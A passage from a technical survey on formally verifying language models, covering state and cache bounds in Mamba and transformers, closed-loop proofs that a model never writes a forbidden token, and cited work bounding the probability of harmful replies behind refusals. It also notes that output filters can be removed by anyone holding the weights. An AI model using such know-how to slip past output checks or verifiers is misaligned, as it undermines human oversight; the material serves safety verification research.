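If the keys and values can be arbitrary within these limits, no single bound on the row's length holds for every sequence length. Suppose each new key is at right angles to the current row and each value equals V. Each update then adds a vector of length V at right angles to the row, so after t steps the row's length is exactly V√t. In two dimensions the row traces a spiral. The best general invariant for the ungated rule must therefore depend on t, like the bounds that Jacoby and colleagues used for recurrent networks, although it grows much more slowly.

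The spiral needs a new key direction at every step, which a trained model may be unable to produce. If the keys and values come from a finite list, the state stays bounded for β = 1, because Aharoni, Duchet and Wajnryb proved in 1984 that successive projections onto finitely many hyperplanes stay bounded in any order. A lowest layer that computes its keys and values from the last four tokens meets this condition, since four tokens have only finitely many combinations. A verifier would still need the size of the bound, which could be very large. In higher layers the keys depend on the whole text, so the theorem doesn't apply.

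The state is bounded for a simpler reason if the old and new values agree, meaning that some fixed row s* gives the right value for every key in the text. Each update with β between 0 and 1 then moves the state's row s closer to s* or leaves the distance unchanged, so a row that starts at zero never becomes longer than twice the length of s*. Growth beyond this bound comes from contradictory associations, where writing one value makes another wrong.

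Some versions of the rule let β rise above 1, which flips the sign of the part of the state along the key. The row's squared length can then increase by up to V²β/(2 − β) per step. This maximum is 19V² at β = 1.9 and grows without limit as β approaches 2. At β = 2, a text that repeats one key while the value alternates between V and −V makes the row 2V longer at every step.

With a gate of at most q and β between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives

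‖s_t‖² ≤ q² ‖s_{t−1}‖² + V², and so ‖s_t‖ ≤ V/√(1 − q²)

For q = 0.999, this bound is 22.4·V, compared with 1,000·V from the simpler argument. It can't be improved without knowing more about the keys, because a text that always produced a key at right angles to the row would bring the row's length arbitrarily close to the bound.

The gate is less useful for a proof the closer its value can come to 1. A verifier can compute the gate's largest possible value from the box for the layer's input. If that value were within about 10^(−21) of 1, like the slowest transitions that Humphries and Midgley's boxes allow under Mamba's own formula, the gated bound would be about 2 × 10^10 times V. The limit of V√t would then be smaller for any text of realistic length.

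## Whether a growing cache rules out the same proofs

An invariant that lists each number in a transformer's cache would have to grow with the text. Programs that use arrays whose length isn't known in advance pose the same problem. Verification researchers handle it with a single statement that, for every i up to the current length, cell i satisfies some condition. The statement stays the same size however long the array becomes. *Verification of Imperative Programs by Constraint Logic Program Transformation* (2013) lists several methods that find such statements automatically.

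The simplest version keeps a single description for the whole array. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* calls this a shrunk array cell and uses it for large arrays where only the range of the stored data matters. *An encoding of array verification problems into array-free Horn clauses* (2015) points out that each write can only add to the set of possible values, because the analysis never determines that an old value is gone. This weakness doesn't matter for a standard cache, since the program never overwrites an entry.

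### One box for every entry

A short derivation gives an invariant of this kind for transformers, although nobody appears to have built a verifier on it. In most current transformers, an attention layer normalises its input before computing the query, key and value. The normalised numbers lie in a bounded set whatever the text is, as they do in Mamba, and each entry of a key or value is a fixed weighted sum of them. The trained weights therefore determine an interval that contains each entry. Many models also rotate pairs of key entries by an angle that depends on the position, but this doesn't change a pair's length, so slightly larger intervals cover the keys at every position.

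The claim that every cached key and value lies in its box is an inductive invariant. It holds trivially for an empty cache. Each step leaves the old entries unchanged and appends new ones that the normalisation has already confined to the box, so the claim holds at every length.

The output of an attention head is a weighted average of the cached values, so it lies in the same box as the values. The same argument bounds a Mamba cell. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*, state explicitly that the output can never leave the convex hull of the values, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. They consider this a defect, so they proposed replacing the softmax. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses the same fact to control rare extreme cases in a proof about long prompts.

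Two groups have published bounds of this type that cover all layers. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study a transformer without normalisation, so they have to work upwards from the embeddings. If every vector entering layer l has length at most A, every vector leaving it has length at most

(1 + ‖W‖)(1 + ‖V‖) A + ‖b‖

where V is the layer's value matrix, and W and b belong to its feed-forward part. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the text, but it grows quickly with depth. If both norms are 1, it quadruples at each layer and reaches about 2 × 10^19 times its original size after 32 layers. Normalisation prevents this, because each layer's box starts afresh.

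In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) prove a more general version that allows any continuous functions in place of the usual ones, provided that the numbers encoding the positions stay bounded.

### A solver query without attention

Jacoby and colleagues replace memory units with bounded free inputs, and the same method works for attention. In every head, a free vector replaces the attention computation and may lie anywhere in the box that bounds the head's value vectors. The resulting feed-forward network computes scores from the current token and these free vectors. It contains no keys and no cache, so the solver's problem is the same size at token 10 as at token 100,000. If the solver finds no violation, the original model has none on text of any length.

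For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the free vectors have 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries in total, one fortieth as many as Mamba-2.8B's state. That is still far too many for the exact solvers, which struggled with recurrent networks of 64 units. But the query does not necessarily grow as the cache grows.

The query lets the solver combine attention outputs that no text would produce together, and few interesting claims hold for every such combination. The claim that the scores stay bounded does hold, but it is hardly worth proving, because most transformers normalise once more just before the readout, which bounds the scores whatever the attention layers do.

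### The lost link to particular tokens

Suppose a head's value is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for every other token, and the model writes a closing bracket only if the head's output is above zero. This model never writes a closing bracket in a text without an opening one, because the head's output is then an average of zeros, which is zero. The proof fails when attention is cut out, because the box for the output runs from 0 to 1 and the solver can set the output to 0.5 even for a text that contains no brackets.

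A stronger invariant fixes this: for every i, either token i is an opening bracket or value i is 0. A verifier can always find statements like this in the lowest layer, because each value depends only on its token, so a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives at most 128,000 values. In higher layers, each entry depends on all the text before it.

Invariants over a growing cache can still be very precise. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) proves by induction that, in a transformer built to simulate an abstract machine, each cached value encodes one particular record in the machine's log, and it gives a formula for which record. However, the designers chose the weights to make this true and assumed that the cache was filled correctly at the start. For a trained model, someone would first have to discover what the entries mean.

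If a claim concerns one important token, such as the start of a password, a verifier could follow that entry alone. *A simple abstraction of arrays and maps by program translation* (2015) does this for arrays. It tracks a single cell at an unspecified position x and ignores reads and writes elsewhere, so whatever it proves holds for every x. Applied to a cache, this would give an attention output of

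w v_x + (1 − w) r

where v_x is the value of the tracked token, w is its weight, and r can be anything in the box. The proof then depends on how large w is.

The weight depends on how far the token's score exceeds the others. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) analyses prompts padded with m irrelevant tokens whose scores are lower by at least Δ, and finds that these tokens' influence depends on m·e^(−Δ). With a gap of 10, a thousand irrelevant tokens receive at most about 4 per cent of the weight, but 22,000 can receive half.

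The boxes for queries and keys limit how large the gap can be. If all scores lie between −S and S, the weight of a single token among t is at most

1 / (1 + (t − 1) e^(−2S))

At 131,072 tokens, the largest share of attention weight that one token can receive is 14 per cent for S = 5 and 99.97 per cent for S = 10. As t increases further, this share falls towards zero for any S. A head with full attention therefore cannot keep most of its weight on one token at every length, so no invariant can prove that it does.

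For a text of fixed length, a verifier can at least compute the exact worst case from the score intervals. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) gives a method for this and notes that no sound method can get a tighter bound from the same information. A tighter bound requires information that the intervals leave out, such as how a token's score relates to its value.

*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) preserves part of this connection. Its method divides the text into a known string and a free string and bounds the total attention weight of each. For example, if 500 known tokens have attention scores of at least 0 and 30 free tokens have attention scores of at most 2, the free tokens receive at most 31 per cent of the weight. The program uses such bounds to compute how much the free string can change the model's scores for the next token.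 If this is less than half the gap between the two highest scores, the free string can't affect the next token.

Stambler and colleagues ran the program on a trained one-layer transformer, with up to 500 known tokens, and let the free string be any reordering of a sentence from *Hamlet* or from a Hemingway novel. The program found proofs for some of the known strings. They also tested whether the guarantee lasts while the model generates text. It lasted for the *Hamlet* sentence with two of the three kinds of known string. In other cases the proof failed after a few tokens. They write that the bounds become too loose to be useful in deeper models.

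### Counters in place of a cache

Some attention layers don't need a separate cache entry for each token. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) studies a class of transformers in which the first layer's output depends only on the last few tokens, the position, and how often each token has occurred. When earlier occurrences of a token have the same score and value, the layer needs only their count. One counter per vocabulary item and a short buffer of recent tokens can then replace the layer's cache exactly.

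Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, verify programs that work this way. The programs are written in C-RASP, a small language that theorists use to describe what transformers can compute. They count the positions so far that satisfy some condition. To recognise balanced brackets, for instance, a program counts the opening brackets, the closing brackets, and the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. The text is balanced if the first two counts are equal and the third is zero.

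Jiang and colleagues translate each count into a variable that goes up by 1 whenever its condition holds. This gives a loop with a fixed list of variables, which they pass to Kind 2, an existing program for checking whether a claim holds at every step of such a loop. In one experiment they searched for smaller versions of known programs and used Kind 2 to prove that each smaller version accepts the same texts as the original, whatever their length. This worked for 15 of 18 test languages within the 300-second limit. The checks took 10 to 91 seconds in total per language.

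The counters have no upper limit, so the method needs a fixed list of variables but not a bounded state. However, Jiang and colleagues verified programs, not trained weights, and those programs classify text rather than generate it. The researchers leave models that generate intermediate reasoning to later work.

### What a fixed list of variables adds

When the state is a fixed list of variables, an invariant can relate them to each other. For example, the proof that every balanced text has an even number of brackets uses the fact that the position always equals the opening count plus the closing count. Each step preserves this equation, although none of the three numbers is bounded. The ellipsoids used for linear recurrences also relate variables, and a fixed-size matrix describes each ellipsoid. No fixed-size matrix can do this for a full cache, and a relation between its entries has to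 be a statement about all pairs of positions, which is harder to find and to check.

Contraction arguments also change, because an early difference between two runs fades in a contracting recurrence but stays in a cache forever. Pasten and colleagues prove that its effect on the output can still fade in one sense. For every ε there is a δ, the same for all lengths, such that changing at most a fraction δ of the tokens, but not the last one, changes the output probabilities by at most ε. In their tests with a prompt of 190 zeros, changing a single zero never altered any model's next token.

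The theorem gives no usable value for δ, and explicit bounds are weak. According to *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026), the effect of changing one earlier token on the output at position j is at most of order (ln j)^(L−1)/j in a model with L layers. Some transformers come within a constant factor of this bound. For 32 layers, (ln j)^(L−1)/j falls below 1 only after about 10^68 tokens.

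Results on how much an attention layer can magnify small changes are similar. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that for bounded inputs the factor grows at most with the square root of the length. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) quotes a bound that doesn't depend on length at all:

‖W_v‖ (1 + 3‖A‖r²) exp(2‖A‖r²)

Here r is the largest length of an input vector, W_v is the value matrix, and A combines the query and key matrices. Both results are for attention in which every token also attends to later tokens. If ‖A‖r² is 10 and ‖W_v‖ is 1, the bound for one layer is about 15 billion, far above even the certificates that Humphries and Midgley computed for whole Mamba blocks.

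The third advantage is that a fixed-size state can repeat. A computer stores each number with finitely many digits, so a model with a fixed-size state has finitely many possible states. If, under greedy decoding, the state and the chosen token after 500 tokens are exactly the same as after 480, the model will repeat the same 20 tokens forever. A single finite run then shows what the model writes at every length for that prompt.

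A full cache never repeats, because each token adds an entry, so repetition in the text is not enough to prove that the model will keep repeating. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to all tokens, and its value is 1 for the first token and 0 for the rest. Its output after t tokens is then 1/t. A model that writes "0" as long as this output is above 0.001 will produce hundreds of identical tokens, but may write something else when t reaches 1,000.

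### Finite context windows

In practice, transformers have a maximum context length. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model that reads at most K tokens from a vocabulary of V is a Markov chain whose states are the possible contexts. It has V + V² + … + V^K states, or roughly V^K. Once the context is full, each new token replaces the oldest. For a small model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, Zekri and colleagues wrote out all 14 states and the probability of every step between them. For GPT-3, they estimated about 10^9632 possible steps.

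A transformer with a finite window is thus also a finite-state system. With a vocabulary of 128,000 and a window of 131,072 tokens, Llama 3 has about 10^669,000 possible contexts. Mamba-2.8B's recurrent state, stored with 16 bits per number, has about 10^25,000,000 possible settings. Most of those settings may be unreachable, but searching every state is infeasible for either model.

The count of contexts assumes that the program recomputes everything from the K tokens that remain. If it instead keeps the old cache and deletes only the oldest entries, the remaining entries in the higher layers still depend on the deleted tokens. This happens in sliding-window attention, where each head reads only the last w entries. An entry in one layer depends on w entries in the layer below, so in a model with L layers a token can influence positions up to L(w − 1) ahead. With 32 layers and a window of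 4,096, that is 131,040 positions. If the position encoding depends only on distances, tokens further back than that have no effect. This is stronger forgetting than contraction provides, and Mamba has no such cut-off.

Sliding windows also fix the list of variables. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer as a recurrent network with an unlimited state, which becomes an ordinary recurrent network if the cache has a maximum size. Their method uses attention to decide which entry to discard, and in some cases it gave nearly the same results with an eighth of the original cache. An important entry may stay in the cache indefinitely, so the cut-off for sliding windows no longer applies, but the number of variables is still fixed.

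### One attention layer in a hybrid

A hybrid model's state grows if even one of its layers uses full attention. A layer with the dimensions of those in Llama 3 8B adds 2,048 numbers to its cache per token, so after 2,560 tokens the cache is as large as the entire recurrent state of Mamba-2.8B.

In an open-loop analysis, the layers below the attention layer receive only the tokens and each other's outputs, so they still form a fixed-state system and all the earlier arguments apply to them. In a closed loop, the attention layer influences which token comes next, so its cache affects even the bottom layer. The whole model can then no longer return to an earlier state.

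The verifier can still remove the one attention layer and replace its output with a vector that can take any value in a box at each step. The other layers then form a recurrence with a fixed list of variables and a bounded disturbance, and the box invariant for their states still holds. Comparisons between two runs are weakened more, because the vectors in the two runs can differ by the full width of the box, so the bound on the difference between the runs no longer shrinks with the alteration. A hybrid whose attention layers all use sliding windows avoids the problem, since its state has a fixed size.

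The growing cache therefore differs in kind from a fixed-size state only when the model uses full attention with no limit on length and the proof needs more than a statement about every entry. Once the operator sets a maximum length, the difference is still large, but it is only one of degree.

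## From a bounded state to a claim about the generated text

The box invariant confines every state number in a Mamba layer to a known interval at every sequence length. An operator, however, wants to know that the model never writes a certain password or command. The box alone rarely proves this. The tokens that make up a password are ordinary pieces of text that the model also uses in other contexts, so each of them usually has the highest score in some reachable state, and the box contains all reachable states. A proof has to show that the model's own choices never lead to such a state when that token would complete the password or command.

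### A worked example

A model with a single state number is enough to show how this works. Its vocabulary consists of two ordinary tokens, a and b, and a forbidden one. After each ordinary token it computes

h′ = h/2 + c/2

where c is 1 for a and −1 for b. If h is above 0.9, the model writes the forbidden token. Otherwise it writes b if h is above 0, and a if not. The state starts at 0, and the claim is that the forbidden token never appears.

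The new state is the average of the old state and c, so h stays between −1 and 1 whatever the tokens are. This interval is too large to prove the claim, since it includes the states between 0.9 and 1. No other open-loop invariant can prove it either, because the claim is false in open loop. A prompt of four a's takes the state to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375, and the model then writes the forbidden token.

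Without a prompt, the model starts writing at h = 0. It writes a, then b, then a again, and the state takes the values 0.5, −0.25, 0.375 and −0.3125, gradually settling into an alternation between 1/3 and −1/3. The interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is an inductive invariant of this closed loop:

- If h is above 0 and at most 0.5, the model writes b, and the next state lies between −0.5 and −0.25.
- If h is between −0.5 and 0, the model writes a, and the next state lies between 0.25 and 0.5.

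No state in this interval exceeds 0.9, so the forbidden token never appears, however long the model writes.

The claim also holds after any prompt that leaves h at 0.9 or below. If h is positive, the model writes b and the next state lies between −0.5 and −0.05. If h is between −1 and 0, the model writes a and the next state lies between 0 and 0.5. Either way, one step brings the state into the interval from −0.5 to 0.5.

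In this small model, the condition on h translates into a condition on the prompt. The state exceeds 0.9 exactly when the last four tokens are all a and the state before them was above −0.6. The prompt baaaa therefore triggers the forbidden token, with h = 0.906, and bbaaaa does not, with h = 0.891. An operator who rejected every prompt ending in four a's would have a proof that no other prompt triggers the forbidden token, but would also reject a few harmless prompts.

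### Token choice as part of the proof

The closed-loop proof depends on the state determining the token. If a verifier instead allowed either token in every state, the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 would grow to −0.75 to 0.75 after one step, and further steps would bring it arbitrarily close to the full box.

A small change in the state can also change which token the model chooses. The states 0.001 and −0.001 are only 0.002 apart, but the model writes b in one and a in the other, and the next states are 0.999 apart. The recurrence is a contraction in open loop, since two runs that receive the same tokens halve their distance at every step, but it is not a contraction in closed loop. A language model has the same problem whenever two tokens have nearly equal scores. This limits the use of Humphries and Midgley's two-run theorem for generated text, because once the two runs choose different tokens,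 their inputs are no longer close.

A verifier therefore has to divide the set of states according to the next token and follow each part separately. With greedy decoding and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the region where a given token has the highest score is defined by 127,999 inequalities, one for each other token. The worked example has two regions, and each becomes a single interval after one step. In a large model, the regions could keep dividing as the text gets longer, and the verifier would have to find a simpler set that covers them all.

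The guarantee also holds only while the model is writing. If the state is −0.25 and a user then types four a's, the state rises to 0.922 and the claim fails. The model runs in open loop whenever it reads a new message from the user or, as an agent, a web page, so the verifier has to show that the state is back in the safe set each time the model resumes writing. For most real models, a claim such as "the model never writes this word" is probably false for arbitrary prompts, because a user can ask the model to repeat the word, so a provable claim has to specify which prompts it covers.

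### Sampling

Everything so far assumes greedy decoding. If the model samples from the softmax probabilities, every token has a positive probability in every state. With V tokens whose scores all lie between −S and S, the probability of any one of them is at least

1 / (1 + (V − 1) e^(2S))

For V = 128,000 and S = 10, this is about 1.6 × 10^(−14), which is above zero, so the claim that a token never appears is false from the first step.

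Over a long text, small probabilities add up. Suppose the model in the example writes its preferred token with probability 99 per cent and the other ordinary token with probability 1 per cent, as long as h is at most 0.9. From its usual state of −1/3 it writes a, which takes the state to 1/3. If it then writes three unlikely a's in a row, the state goes through 2/3 and 5/6 to 11/12, which is above 0.9. The chance of this is about one in a million each time, and the model returns to −1/3 about once every two tokens, so the forbidden token appears after roughly two million tokens on average. If the model never stops, it will write the forbidden token with probability 1. If it stops with probability 1 in 1,000 after each token, about one reply in 2,000 contains the forbidden token.

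An operator can make absolute claims possible again by removing unlikely tokens before sampling. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual rules. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. All other tokens get probability zero. In the example, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 removes the 1 per cent token, and the greedy proof applies unchanged.

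Usually more than one token survives the cut, so the proof has to cover each one. Suppose both ordinary tokens survive whenever h is within 0.2 of zero. From those states h can move to between 0.4 and 0.6 or between −0.6 and −0.4, so the invariant widens to the interval from −0.6 to 0.6. The claim still holds, and would fail only if both tokens could survive at states above 0.8, because then a could take the state past 0.9. With ordinary softmax sampling, a verifier can prove at most that the probability of a violation is small.

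### Stating a property of text

The forbidden event in the example is a single token. To check for longer strings, the verifier has to keep track of part of the text, which it can do with a finite automaton, a machine that reads tokens one by one and moves between a fixed number of states. For an eight-token password, nine states are enough to record how many of its opening tokens, from zero to eight, the latest tokens match. The last state means that the complete password has appeared.

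The verifier then treats the model and the automaton as one system, whose state is the pair of their states. If the model has a fixed-size state, so does the combined system, and an invariant can give a different set of model states for each state of the automaton. Such an invariant can be used to prove that the model in the worked example, starting from 0, never writes the token a twice in a row. After an a, h lies between 0.25 and 0.5, so the next token is b. After a b, h lies between −0.5 and −0.25, so the next token is a. A single interval containing every value of h would not be enough for this proof, because it would not separate the values that follow an a from those that follow a b.

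Regular expressions, the search patterns used in text editors, can describe many such properties, such as "Alice and Bob occur two positions apart", an example from Sun and Meel's *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026). An expression with k symbols can be turned into an automaton with k + 1 states if the automaton may be in several states at once. If it must be in exactly one state at a time, it may need exponentially more states.

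For properties of this kind, an operator may not need a proof about the model. A separate program can follow the automaton during generation and block every token that would violate the rule, whether the model is a transformer or has a fixed-size state. However, anyone who has a copy of the weights can remove this filter, as Wadhwa and colleagues point out. Blocking also distorts the probabilities of the replies that comply, as Sun and Meel note. Suppose 90 per cent of a model's replies begin with x and the rest with y. If 99 per cent of the replies beginning with x break the rule and none of the others do, only about 8 per cent of the replies that comply begin with x. With blocking, 90 per cent of replies still begin with x, because the program acts only when the next token would break the rule, and by then the reply has already begun.

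Harmfulness and toxicity cannot be written as a regular expression, so researchers instead use a judge, a program that classifies a text as acceptable or unacceptable. Wadhwa and colleagues use three judges: a list of 3,294 leaked email addresses, a set of rules for detecting insecure code, and a neural network called Detoxify that scores toxicity. The guarantee is relative to the judge, so it does not cover insults that Detoxify misses. A judge may also reject the beginning of a text but accept the whole, in which case the property is not a safety property. To prevent this, Wadhwa and colleagues count a reply as toxic if Detoxify gives the reply or any beginning of it a score of at least 0.5.

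A method that examines texts one at a time can treat the judge as a black box, because it only needs verdicts on the texts it examines. An inductive proof covers infinitely many texts, so the verifier needs a description of the judge's internal computation and must include the judge's state in the invariant. The combined state still has a fixed size if the judge is a recurrent classifier that reads each token as the model writes it. A transformer judge adds a cache that grows with the text, even though the generator has none.

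### Bounding probabilities by exploring continuations

Several research groups have computed bounds on the probability that a language model's reply has some property. Their methods work for any architecture that provides the probability of each next token. They start from one prompt and build a tree of possible continuations. If the replies found so far that violate the property have total probability v, and the unexplored part of the tree has probability r, the probability of a violation lies between v and v + r. The methods differ mainly in which branches they explore and whether they report r.

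In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) turned the tree into a Markov chain. At each step they kept the most probable tokens until the total probability reached a threshold α or they had k tokens, and sent the remaining probability to an end state. They tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on outputs of 2 to 10 tokens. In one test, Mistral-7B continued "The player won because" for five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. The chain had 255,085 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check. The computed probability that the text would lean towards male terms was 3.65 per cent.

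That answer is exact for the reduced tree but only a lower bound for Mistral-7B itself. Keeping 80 per cent of the probability at each step guarantees only 0.8^5, or 33 per cent, of the total after five steps, and less if the limit of 15 tokens takes effect first. The discarded part could contain many more texts of the same kind.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, used the same rule to look for harmful replies that a model could give instead of a refusal. With greedy decoding, all four models they tested, which had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, refused all 100 harmful requests. They then explored eight tokens with at most two branches per step, so each tree had at most 256 leaves, and another language model judged the leaves. The harmful share was 0.211 for Mistral-7B and between 0.002 and 0.004 for the other three.

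The trees would be guaranteed to contain 92 per cent of the probability only if two tokens always reached the threshold of 99 per cent. Eight tokens are also very few for judging harm, but the scores do predict what longer replies contain. For 540 combinations of a request and a prompt template, Kapoor and colleagues drew 100 full replies per model and had a different judge classify them. The rank correlation between these classifications and the eight-token scores was between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model. All the probabilities depend on the original judge, and Kapoor and colleagues say that a different version of it might change the results.

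Spieker and colleagues report the unexplored probability. For their best manufacturing planner, which has a vocabulary of 53 tokens, the average probability of a valid plan was at least 0.974. They also checked the order of the planned operations and found no misordered plan in the explored part. By their theorem, the average probability of a misordered plan is therefore at most 0.026. When they lowered the threshold for discarding a token from 0.5 to 0.01 per cent, 1.9 per cent of the probability was still unexplored, because the model spreads that probability over many very unlikely plans.

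The second test used a model with 87 million parameters that writes molecules as strings of characters. With a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens and a limit of 20 tokens, the average chain had 13,150 states, and each prompt took nearly nine minutes. A chemistry program checked whether the strings were valid molecules. For prompts that led to at least one valid molecule, about two thirds of the probability of complete strings still belonged to invalid ones.

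Wadhwa and colleagues obtained two-sided bounds for much larger models. Their program, BEAVER, always picks the most probable unfinished reply, runs the model once to get the probabilities of all next tokens, and adds the new branches to a tree of replies. It counts any branch it drops to save memory as unexplored, so the bounds remain valid whenever the user stops the program. They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task, many of them written to provoke bad behaviour, and limited replies to 16 or 32 tokens. They called a prompt risky if less than 90 per cent of the probability goes to acceptable replies, and safe otherwise.

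For Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER proved that 279 of the 300 toxicity prompts were risky and 1 was safe, and left 20 undecided. A verifier that adds up the probabilities of randomly sampled replies proved 34 risky and none safe. On the code task, BEAVER proved 155 prompts risky and 25 safe, and left 120 undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes. A prompt counts as safe even if up to a tenth of its replies violate the rule.

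Longer replies are the main difficulty, and a better search order would not remove it. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that any method of this type must run the model on every unfinished reply with a probability above some tolerance if it is to resolve every reply above that tolerance. They also proved that BEAVER runs the model on no others. In most of their tests the tolerance was 0.001. If each new token halves the probability of a typical reply, that reply falls below 0.001 after ten tokens, and BEAVER does not explore what follows. For reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, they therefore sampled the reasoning and computed bounds only for the answer. On the code task, when the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, BEAVER still proved that the answer was risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for another.

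Nazeri and colleagues reached 128 tokens by giving up the upper bound. Their program searches for branches likely to become harmful. To guide the search, they compared the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies and used the average difference as a direction to look for. The proof holds even if this direction is misleading, because the program adds up only the probabilities of harmful replies it has found.

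In one test, the model Llama 3.2 3B received a dangerous request for a list of ingredients, and any reply that named one of three chemicals counted as harmful. After generating 1,000 tokens in total at the normal sampling temperature, the search had proved that the probability of a harmful reply was at least 4 × 10^(−7). Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation found no harmful reply, which showed with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability was below 5.2 per cent. These two bounds are about five orders of magnitude apart, and the true value could be anywhere between them. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million by the same formula would require about 3.7 million sampled replies, none of them harmful.

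| Work | Models | Tokens generated | Bounds for the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | up to 7 billion parameters | 2–10 | lower |
| Kapoor and colleagues | 1.5–8 billion parameters | 8 | lower |
| Spieker and colleagues | up to 87 million parameters | up to 20 | lower and upper |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 4–70 billion parameters | up to 16 or 32 | lower and upper |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 | up to 128 | lower |

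### What a fixed state could add

All five methods treat two different texts as separate branches, even if the model would continue them in almost the same way. A fixed-size state would let a verifier merge such branches. In the worked example, two texts that end in the same ten tokens leave states that differ by at most 2/1,024, or about 0.002. The verifier can therefore divide the interval from −1 to 1 into 1,024 cells, one for each possible ten-token ending, and build a Markov chain from them. There are more than 4 billion texts of 32 tokens, but the chain has 1,024 states for texts of any length from ten tokens up.

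With the 1 per cent sampling rule, this chain is almost exact. The token probabilities depend only on whether h is above 0 and whether it is above 0.9. Zero lies on the border between two cells, and only one cell contains states on both sides of 0.9. Counting that cell as forbidden gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and counting it as allowed gives a lower bound. Unlike a tree, the chain can return to earlier states, so a standard calculation also gives these bounds for text of unlimited length.

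In a real model the token probabilities would vary within each cell, and the resulting errors would add up. If merging changes the probabilities at each step by up to 0.001 in total, the error after 1,000 steps could be as large as 1, and the bound would be useless. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) shows that some growth of this kind is unavoidable when a machine imitates a known random source and the tokens it writes determine its state. For a class of simple sources with two hidden states, generating T tokens with a total error of at most ε requires on the order of log(T/ε) bits of memory. If the permitted error is instead a fixed amount per token, the memory required no longer depends on T.

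A logarithm grows slowly, so length is a minor problem for such simple sources. Feng and Meng point out another problem that may matter more. If a machine gives two histories the same state, it also gives them the same state after every common continuation. For example, a verifier might merge a prompt that contains a password with one that doesn't, because the model's states happen to be close. If a user later asks the model for the password, the verifier can no longer distinguish the two cases, and its bounds have to allow for both.

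Errors don't accumulate in an absolute proof. If no state in any reachable cell lets the model write a forbidden token, the claim holds for text of any length, however coarse the cells are. This works only with greedy or truncated decoding, and the verifier has to include every cell the next step could reach.

The number of cells is a serious obstacle for a model of realistic size. Dividing the range of each of Mamba-2.8B's 5,242,880 state numbers in half gives about 10^1,578,000 cells. A verifier would have to create cells only around states it had reached, and merge a new state into an existing cell if it is close enough. It would also need a bound on how far two slightly different states can drift apart when they receive the same tokens. In Mamba's bottom layer they can't drift apart once the convolution buffers agree, because both runs then have the same transitions. In higher layers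 the transitions can differ, and a small difference in the state can grow.

None of the five projects merges texts by their internal state, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried this for generated text. Spieker and colleagues list architectures other than GPT and much longer outputs as untested. In the nearest existing approach, Sun and Meel sample replies from a language model and use them to train a simpler one, a hidden Markov model, which generates text by moving at random between a fixed number of hidden states. A program can efficiently estimate the probability that the rest of a text generated by the hidden Markov model will match a regular expression. It does this by working backwards from the end over pairs of a hidden state and an automaton state. Sun and Meel use these estimates to steer the language model towards replies that match. The error guarantee covers the calculation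 on the hidden Markov model, but there is no bound on how far that model's probabilities are from the language model's.

Merging would also help with replies that have no length limit. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that BEAVER's bounds converge to the true probability even without a limit, if the model stops with probability 1. This condition holds with ordinary softmax sampling and bounded scores, because the end-of-text token has at least a tiny fixed probability at every step. It can fail with greedy or truncated decoding, where a model may repeat itself forever.

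*Formal Reasoning about Performance Models* (2026) gives a rule that could prove termination in such cases. The rule can prove that a random process whose state includes continuous quantities reaches a goal with probability 1. The user must supply an invariant that the process cannot leave before it reaches the goal, a measure of distance from the goal that does not increase on average, and a second function that shows progress among states within any given distance. For a fixed-state model, the goal would be the end-of-text token, and the invariant and both functions would refer to the same list of variables at every step. Finding all three for a trained model would be at least as hard as finding an invariant alone.

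## How hard the exact verification problem is

Each of the methods so far can fail to prove a true claim. Better methods will fail less often, but none can succeed every time, because the exact question is undecidable even for models with a fixed list of state variables.

Alsmann and Lange proved this for the simplest form of the question. Their state-space model reads a text and either accepts or rejects it, and the satisfiability problem asks whether it accepts any text. If accepting represents something bad happening, a "no" answer proves that it never happens, for inputs of any length. Most questions about a model's behaviour include this one as a special case, so they are at least as hard.

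### A model that checks a counter machine

The proof uses Minsky machines, which are very simple computers with a finite program and two counters that hold whole numbers. An instruction can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it or test whether it is zero. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it halts.

For any given machine, Alsmann and Lange construct a state-space model that accepts a text only if it is a correct record of a run that halts. Each token names an action and the program state to which it leads. The model has three layers:

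- The first layer adds up the counters. It has a state number with a transition of 1 for each counter, and each token adds 1, −1 or 0.
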